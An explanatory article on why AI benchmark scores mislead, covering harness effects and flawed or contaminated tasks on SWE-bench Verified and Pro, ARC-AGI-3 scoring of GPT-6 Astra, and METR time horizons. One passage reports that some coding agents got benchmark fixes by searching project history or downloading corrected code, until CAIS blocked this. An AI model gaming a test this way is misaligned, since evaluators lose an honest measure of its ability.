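Pro scores also depend on the harness. CAIS tested several models in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line, and compared the results with the companies' results. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists results for the same models from Scale AI's more uniform set-up, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way.

| Model | Company's score | Scale AI's score | CAIS's score |
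|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% |

The companies' scores are not always the highest. The harness can also change which model comes first. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 in the first two columns but trails it by six points in the third. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, its score rose to 54.7%. GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of the model, gained much more, going from 37.4% with the command line alone to 52.1% in Codex.

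Willison notes that using the same prompt for every model, as Bash Only does, is fair but leaves out the quality of the harnesses and prompts that companies have built for their own models. The same applies to any uniform set-up. A company that will use GPT-5.4 nano in Codex learns more from the 52.1%. Even Scale AI did not keep its set-up fully uniform, because it ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in one harness and Opus 4.5 in another.

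Scale AI has also published three different Pro scores for the same release of GPT-5. Deng and colleagues reported 23.3% at the benchmark's launch. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* site later gave 36.3%, with no cost limit and up to 250 steps per task. Scale Labs now lists 41.8% under the same limits, although the text above the table still gives 23.3%. Some of Scale AI's runs had a cost limit and a maximum of 50 steps, probably including the launch run. Scale AI also removed some outdated tests in early 2026, according to the benchmark's code repository, including tests that passed only if the year was 2025. A correct solution could have failed such a test, so the removal may explain part of the later rise.

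By November 2026, the highest company-reported score on Pro was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and the highest on Scale AI's leaderboard was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The harness can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because these are different models and Scale AI has not listed Opus 5.5. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* makes this mistake when it attributes the spread among three earlier top scores, 80.3%, 59.1% and 47.1%, to harnesses and subsets. Those scores also belong to different models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

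### The 23 tasks OpenAI left out

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It seemed narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier with a score of 74.5% (Buntz, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 boosts AI coding and research with 64K context*; InfoQ, 2025).

But OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) discloses this below the chart and lists the 23 missing tasks in a footnote. If they count as failures, the score becomes

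$$\frac{0.749 \times 477}{500} \approx 71.5\%$$

which is three points below Anthropic's score on all 500.

OpenAI said it left out the 23 tasks because solutions to them "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". If a test fails even for a correct solution, a failure is not evidence that the model got the task wrong. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* confirms that such omissions were fairly common. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and moved to all 500. Epoch AI itself uses 484. Typical causes are incompatible software versions and tests that need internet access.

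There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not choose the 23 tasks to flatter GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, lists the same 23 tasks. That post also explains that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures, but the GPT-5 post does not give an equivalent figure.

Counting every missing task as a failure is the harshest assumption. GPT-5 would have scored 76.1% if it had solved all 23, and would have tied Opus 4.1 by solving about 15, a lower success rate than it achieved on the other 477. Epoch AI found that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change the score of the smaller GPT-5 mini by only 0.1 points. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16 on the official leaderboard, which means that many tasks that fail on one company's computers work elsewhere.

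The confidence interval for 74.9% on 477 tasks is also about 3.9 points either way, much wider than the original lead of 0.4 points, so neither company could show that its model was better. Vals AI ranked GPT-5 first in August 2025, ahead of the older Claude Sonnet 4. In its current table, GPT-5 scores 69.0% on all 500 tasks with a simple harness, but Opus 4.1 has no score.

### Faulty tests in Verified

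By early 2026, progress on Verified seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause and reported the result in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every flaw they reported.

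OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the issue did not mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not request. Another 5.1% had other problems.

One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue does not mention. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import, before the tests check what its code does.

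In another task, the original programmer fixed three bugs in a SymPy function with a single change. The model gets a description of only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is easy to apply to the wrong total. It refers to 82 of 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The online guide Theory Delta applies it to the whole benchmark, stating that "59.4% of test cases" in Verified were flawed. Moen's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, comes closer because it limits the figure to failures. But OpenAI counted tasks, not tests, and o3 had solved some of the 138 in some of its runs.

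The 16.4% is probably a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks can be passed, since o3 did so consistently, but some may accept incomplete solutions. Even the minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They reviewed 40 of the tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, found 14 to be invalid, and extrapolated. As with FrontierMath, a more thorough review found many more errors.

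### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django version numbers). The model had evidently learned this from Django's release notes or a similar text, which gave it the name that the hidden tests would check for.

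To find out how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one of its own models and two from other companies about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one fix from a short fragment of the issue.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment there word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a task and gave details of the issue and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

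GPT-5 had the solutions in front of it and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks, then reviewed those cases by hand. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, but it may have guessed some of the required names.

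OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites this reversal in a call for audit trails. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the test, since a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record of 80.9% at the time. But it published examples that anyone can check, and one of its own models was among the contaminated ones.

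Later scores support the concern. If 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Vals AI's table has ten models at 92% or higher, all run in the same simple harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Memory of the original fixes probably explains part of this, because careful reasoning cannot reliably produce a function name that appears nowhere in the task. Better models may also correctly guess more often what a programmer would have named a function, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

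### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It had found contamination in Pro too, but less often than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviewed Pro's public set in a similar way and retracted the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken.

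The 30% figure lies between two counts. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed. Based on their reports, a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken (34.1%). Neither review covered tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

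Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the `get_annotation` problem by adding a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. OpenAI still found tests that demanded unstated details. Other tasks had incomplete or misleading descriptions. In others, the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

A model can score above 70% without cheating on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken, because broken tasks are not necessarily impossible. Those with weak tests are too easy. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the researcher working with AI agents did so in about 30 (4.1%).

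However, weak tests alone cannot explain the top score. A score of 80.3% means the model solved 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have solved at least 56 broken ones, and weak tests can have been the main flaw in only about 30 of those. By the higher count, it must have solved at least 105 broken tasks, and weak tests were the main flaw in at most about 69. Either way, the model passed dozens of tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code.

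Some models have also looked up the answer. CAIS found that agents could search a project's stored history for the later fix or download the corrected code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub to prevent this, but warned that more capable models might find other ways. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Whether a company's score includes copied solutions depends on how carefully the company set up its test.

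### How much of the progress is real

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% overstates the progress on SWE-bench Pro because the two scores come from different test conditions. The first matches Scale AI's launch result for GPT-5, which probably used tight limits. The second matches Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own harness. GPT-5 reached 41.8% with looser limits and corrected tests. Using that score as a fairer starting point removes about a third of the rise.

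The broken tasks cannot explain the rest. Suppose GPT-5 failed every broken task and Claude Fable 5 solved every one, which is the assumption most favourable to GPT-5. Their scores on the sound tasks would then be:

| | If 200 tasks are broken | If 249 tasks are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| GPT-5, at most | 57% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5, at least | 73% | 70% |

Fable 5 is still ahead, and the real difference is probably much larger. This calculation treats all the other tasks as sound and does not correct for contamination or for Anthropic's harness.

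Pro's commercial set offers a better check on contamination because its code is private. At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Only GPT-5's drop is clearly too large to be due to chance, and the startups' code in the commercial set may just be harder. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 47.1% on the commercial set, according to Wombatech. Part of the improvement over Opus 4.1 may again come from looser limits. But if looser limits had helped Opus 4.1 as much as the various changes helped GPT-5 on the public set, it would have reached only about 36%. The remaining 11 points are hard to attribute to memorised answers.

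The flaws also made models look weaker than they were. In early 2026, the leading company-reported scores on Verified were 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models were already close to the limit, because a model without any memory of the fixes could hardly have scored above 84%. A reader could easily have concluded from the similar scores that AI coding had stalled, but they showed little about how good the models were at harder work. On Vals AI's harness, GPT-5 had solved 26% of the 42 Verified tasks that would take a person one to four hours, while Claude Opus 5 later solved 90%. Contamination may have contributed to that rise, but Opus 5's overall score of 97.0% means it solved at least 96% of the 418 tasks OpenAI did not find to be flawed.

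Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects without help. Models have since saturated it, but contamination makes this weaker evidence than Brand and Denain expected. They also noted that the test is narrow. Experienced engineers would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and nearly half come from Django. The reviewers also selected issues with clear descriptions, while professional programmers often have to find out what is wanted before they can start.

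Tests on private company code give much lower scores. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tests models on work such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks. Specific Labs licensed the code from real businesses, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, each worth ten points, and a different ten could have given a very different score. The result is a reason to doubt that a model with 97% on Verified can do nearly all of a programmer's work, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much the model can do.

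## One model, scores from 17.5% to 99.9%: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize published twelve scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the third edition of Chollet's benchmark. The scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%, although they all come from the same set of games. A different harness added between 36 and 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Pro, a different harness added 15 points to GPT-5.4 nano's score.

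The benchmark has 135 puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover what the keys do and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth move, but it never worked out the aim and scored 0% on that game.

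Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test leading models and keeps the remaining 55 for its prize contest. It calls the 55 test games "semi-private" because the AI companies' servers receive them during a test.

### A score for efficiency

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

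$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying moves at random.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 4.8% of the game score and the last 28.6%. A model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the baseline, gets 6/21, or 28.6%, although it has finished half the levels. Extra credit for fast levels cannot make up for an unfinished one, because the game score is capped at the combined weight of the completed levels. The overall score is the average over all games.

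According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to save money. A model that finishes right at this limit therefore earns about 4% for the level, and a model that hasn't finished by then fails it.

### "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put these two sentences at the centre of the launch in March. The 0.26% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly higher, at 0.37%.

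Solving even one of the 55 games at the baseline's pace would have given the model 1.8%, so 0.26% can't be the share of games it solved. If every game had six levels, a model could get 0.26% by completing the first level of three games as efficiently as the baseline, or by completing the first level of all 55 games with 4.3 times as many actions as the baseline. Readers can't tell these two models apart from the score alone, though the second has learned something about every game.

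Completing a level can add very little to a game's score. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a seven-level game in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for the game, which implies a baseline of 28 actions for that level. It also finished the first level of an eight-level game but scored only 0.15%, so it must have taken more than four times as many actions as that level's baseline.

The 100% for humans means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. In the results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% under the rules for models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained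 humans* pointed out at the launch that the scores for people and machines were not on the same scale.

A fairer launch claim would have compared a score of roughly 50% for people with 0.26% for AI. The slogan was right that the models of March 2026 were still far behind people, but it was misleading about the size of the gap.

### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions used by the second-best of the ten or so players. That player could differ from level to level, so even someone who played very well on every level could score below 100%.

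ARC Prize announced a new baseline on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even. ARC Prize made the change partly because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the lowest number of actions, however well the player did afterwards.

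Suppose ten people complete a level, the second-best in 15 actions and the sixth-best in 25. A model that needs 30 actions scores (15/30)², or 25%, under the old rule and (25/30)², or 69%, under the new one.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer lower the score of an otherwise excellent game. In a five-level game, a model that gets 50% on the third level and the maximum on the others used to score 90% and now scores 100%. A model can therefore score 100% overall even if it is slower than the median player on some levels, although ARC Prize still describes that score as matching or beating the median player on every level.

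According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that few people finish the hardest levels. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the last level, so the median player is still the second-best.

These are the baselines behind the best-known scores:

| Published | Model | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
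| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | Second-best player |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | Second-best player |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Median player |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Median player |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 17.5% to 99.9% | Median player |

ARC Prize names the median explicitly for Astra. For the May and July scores, it follows from the dates.

Later accounts of the launch give different numbers. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Opus 4.6 led the first ranking with 0.50%. Opus 4.6 probably got this score when ARC Prize rescored the old run under the new rules. If so, the change doubled its score and moved it from third place to first, ahead of Gemini.

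Doubling a score of 0.25% adds only 0.25 percentage points, so the new baseline explains almost none of the progress since March. It could matter more for a model that plays at nearly human efficiency, as the 30-action example shows.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The same question of which people a model should have to match had come up three years earlier. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Many readers took this to mean that it had beaten 90% of aspiring lawyers.

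Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile when compared with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed in July, and they score lower than test-takers in general. Compared with the July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

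GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, regardless of which group it is compared with. The appropriate group for a comparison with practising lawyers is the people who passed, though the exam tests only part of a lawyer's work. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is similarly strict because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level.

### Twelve scores for one model

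*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

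| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

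The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in both effort setting and harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both runs use "max" effort and 81 points when both use "low". Effort changes the score a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores, including "high" scoring above "max", may be due to chance.

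Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize does not explain why. With no private reasoning, the model may work through the problem in its visible replies, which the harness can carry forward. At low effort, it may reason privately instead, and that reasoning is then lost.

The higher-scoring runs also cost less, because a model that gets stuck keeps making moves that cost money. On games solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Human testers still cost much less. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game.

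### How much was the harness and how much the model

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This is a good argument that the harness mattered more than the effort setting. But it does not support the claim in the title, because an older model did far worse in a similar harness.

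That model is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. According to a note in the launch material, quoted by Hacker News commenter intenex, OpenAI had estimated that it would score around 30% in the harness used for Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |

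The model affected scores more than the harness did. Switching from Sol to Astra adds 55 points in the Standard harness and about 70 in the other harness, while changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The estimate for Sol comes from OpenAI, but it fits the company's earlier test on the public games, where the same features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

According to Constantin, the most widely spread comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had also used this comparison. Like Google's chart of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, it compares a new model's score under its best conditions with an older model's score under ordinary ones. Readers who saw only these two numbers would think Astra scored almost 13 times as high as Sol, when the ratio within either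 harness is between 3 and 8.

### The case for a minimal harness and the case against it

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model copes with something new. If engineers write a harness for these games, part of the score reflects the engineers' intelligence. According to the technical paper, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the others. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but in another it scored 0% both times. The paper concludes that such gains do not carry over to unfamiliar games. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither game was one of the original three, so the harness apparently carried over to some new games but not others.

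A later example supports ARC Prize's concern better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness. Part of the gain came from rerunning any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. But when a harness raises a score this much, it is hard to say what the model could have done without it.

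OpenAI, which had an interest in higher scores, made most of the case against the minimal harness. In July 2026, the company examined Sol's games and found that the harness discarded all of the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI noted that its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning and can do so in its own products. With both problems fixed, Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and produced a sixth as much text.

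This is a strong objection because the benchmark is meant to compare models with people, and the people who took the test could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The harness may also have been less neutral than it seemed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

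The headline of that article is also doubtful because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which almost certainly comes from the semi-private games. The Opus 5 score is probably semi-private since it was about four times the previous record, Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI estimates that Sol would score about 30% on the semi-private games, which would put the two models level.

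Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He told critics that harnesses made for the benchmark are still not allowed, but that general settings available to any customer are fair "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them. In its view, the Standard harness allows models to be compared under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

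Publishing both scores is the right solution, since customers who use Astra in OpenAI's own products get the context features. But readers cannot yet use the 99.9% score to rank Astra against rivals that ARC Prize has tested only in the Standard harness. The 62.7% score, which was also a record, is better for that comparison.

### Which number the news reports chose

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's post on X, which Marcus reproduced, first reported 63%, then 99% with the new adapter. It also said that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of levels but didn't mention that this result came from the adapter, so a reader could easily associate it with the 63% score.

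Buntz put 62.7% in the headline and explained both harnesses in the opening paragraph. The headline's phrase "custom adapter" may suggest software written for these games, but OpenAI also uses the adapter's features elsewhere. Willison led with 99.9% but gave the other score, the harnesses and the costs in the same sentence. Either number can come first without misleading readers if the other number and the reason for the difference follow.

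TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* compared Astra's 99.9% with 48% for the average human tester. It presented the result as partial support for OpenAI president Greg Brockman's view that AGI had arrived. The comparison is better than ARC Prize's in March because both scores measure efficiency, but the 48% is OpenAI's estimate for the public games, and Astra played the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's technical paper says the semi-private games are harder, while its current testing policy says the public ones are. Sol's lower score on the semi-private games is consistent with the paper.

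The difference between the sets is unlikely to reverse the result. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain inefficient even after models learned to finish the games, and it now concedes that Astra has passed the human baseline. It does not consider this proof of AGI because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. But whichever harness is used, anyone who took the 0.26% score in March as a sign that models would struggle with unfamiliar games for years was wrong within six months.

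## A chart whose unit is misunderstood: METR's time horizons

While ARC-AGI-3 compares a model's moves with a person's, the evaluation group METR measures models by how long tasks take a person. Its best-known chart shows the "time horizon" of each leading AI model by release date. The horizons have grown from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In December 2025, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that METR expected the model to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure is easily misread as meaning that the model could work alone for nearly five hours, or that a company could hand it half a day's work.

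### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for one hour and four hours is two hours. If there are no usable times for a task, it relies on an estimate.
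2. The model attempts the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% gives the horizon.

The curve is a logistic function. In a form equivalent to the one in a March 2026 note by METR, the chance of success is

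$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8 (both invented). Its 80% horizon is then 4 × (1/4)^1.25 hours, or about 42 minutes. The rest of its curve looks like this:

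| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 42 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 64% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 36% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about as large for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The invented model in the table still completes a quarter of the 16-hour tasks, so a model's horizon is not the longest task it can complete.

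### What people take the hours to mean

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists took it as proof that artificial general intelligence is close, people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure any of these things. METR's Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph", as quoted by the writer Derek Thompson. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, has said that people strip out the caveats.

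Nine months after the paper, Kwa listed the misreadings in a note for METR. The first is that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently. The hours are actually how long a task takes a person, used as a measure of its difficulty. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, so a "four-hour task" may take it less than an hour.

Other descriptions leave out the success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method correctly but also describes the result as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". Poleg's *The Task Horizon* states the 50% success rate in the first sentence but then refers to work that AI "can complete reliably".

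The 50% is an average across tasks, though even readers who know about it may assume that the model has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only with some tasks.

A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can delegate four-hour jobs. METR's testers came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need much less than four hours for the same work. The tasks were also self-contained and had clear criteria for success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

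The value of a 50% success rate depends on how hard it is to check the result. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours, and the employee must do it from scratch whenever the AI fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, the employee spends 2 hours 20 minutes on average and saves 100 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the AI saves no time. Kwa writes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the invented curve above, the model would reach that rate only on tasks of under two minutes, although METR has too few tasks to measure horizons well at such high success rates.

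Finally, a horizon for software does not apply to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, with less robust data. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.5, its software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to three to seven minutes for visual computer use. Kwa puts the horizon of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

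The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* used this variation to explain why AI with an hour-long horizon had not automated most ten-minute tasks. It also pointed out that the horizon can understate what models can do, because they could already find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

### How precise the 4 hours 49 minutes was

METR published the figure for Opus 4.5 with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower. Repeating only the middle figure makes a rough estimate look accurate to the minute. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

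The interval was so wide because the model was almost too capable for the test to measure. METR's set had few tasks longer than two hours, so the upper part of the curve rested on a handful of results. As on other benchmarks, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimate for any single model.

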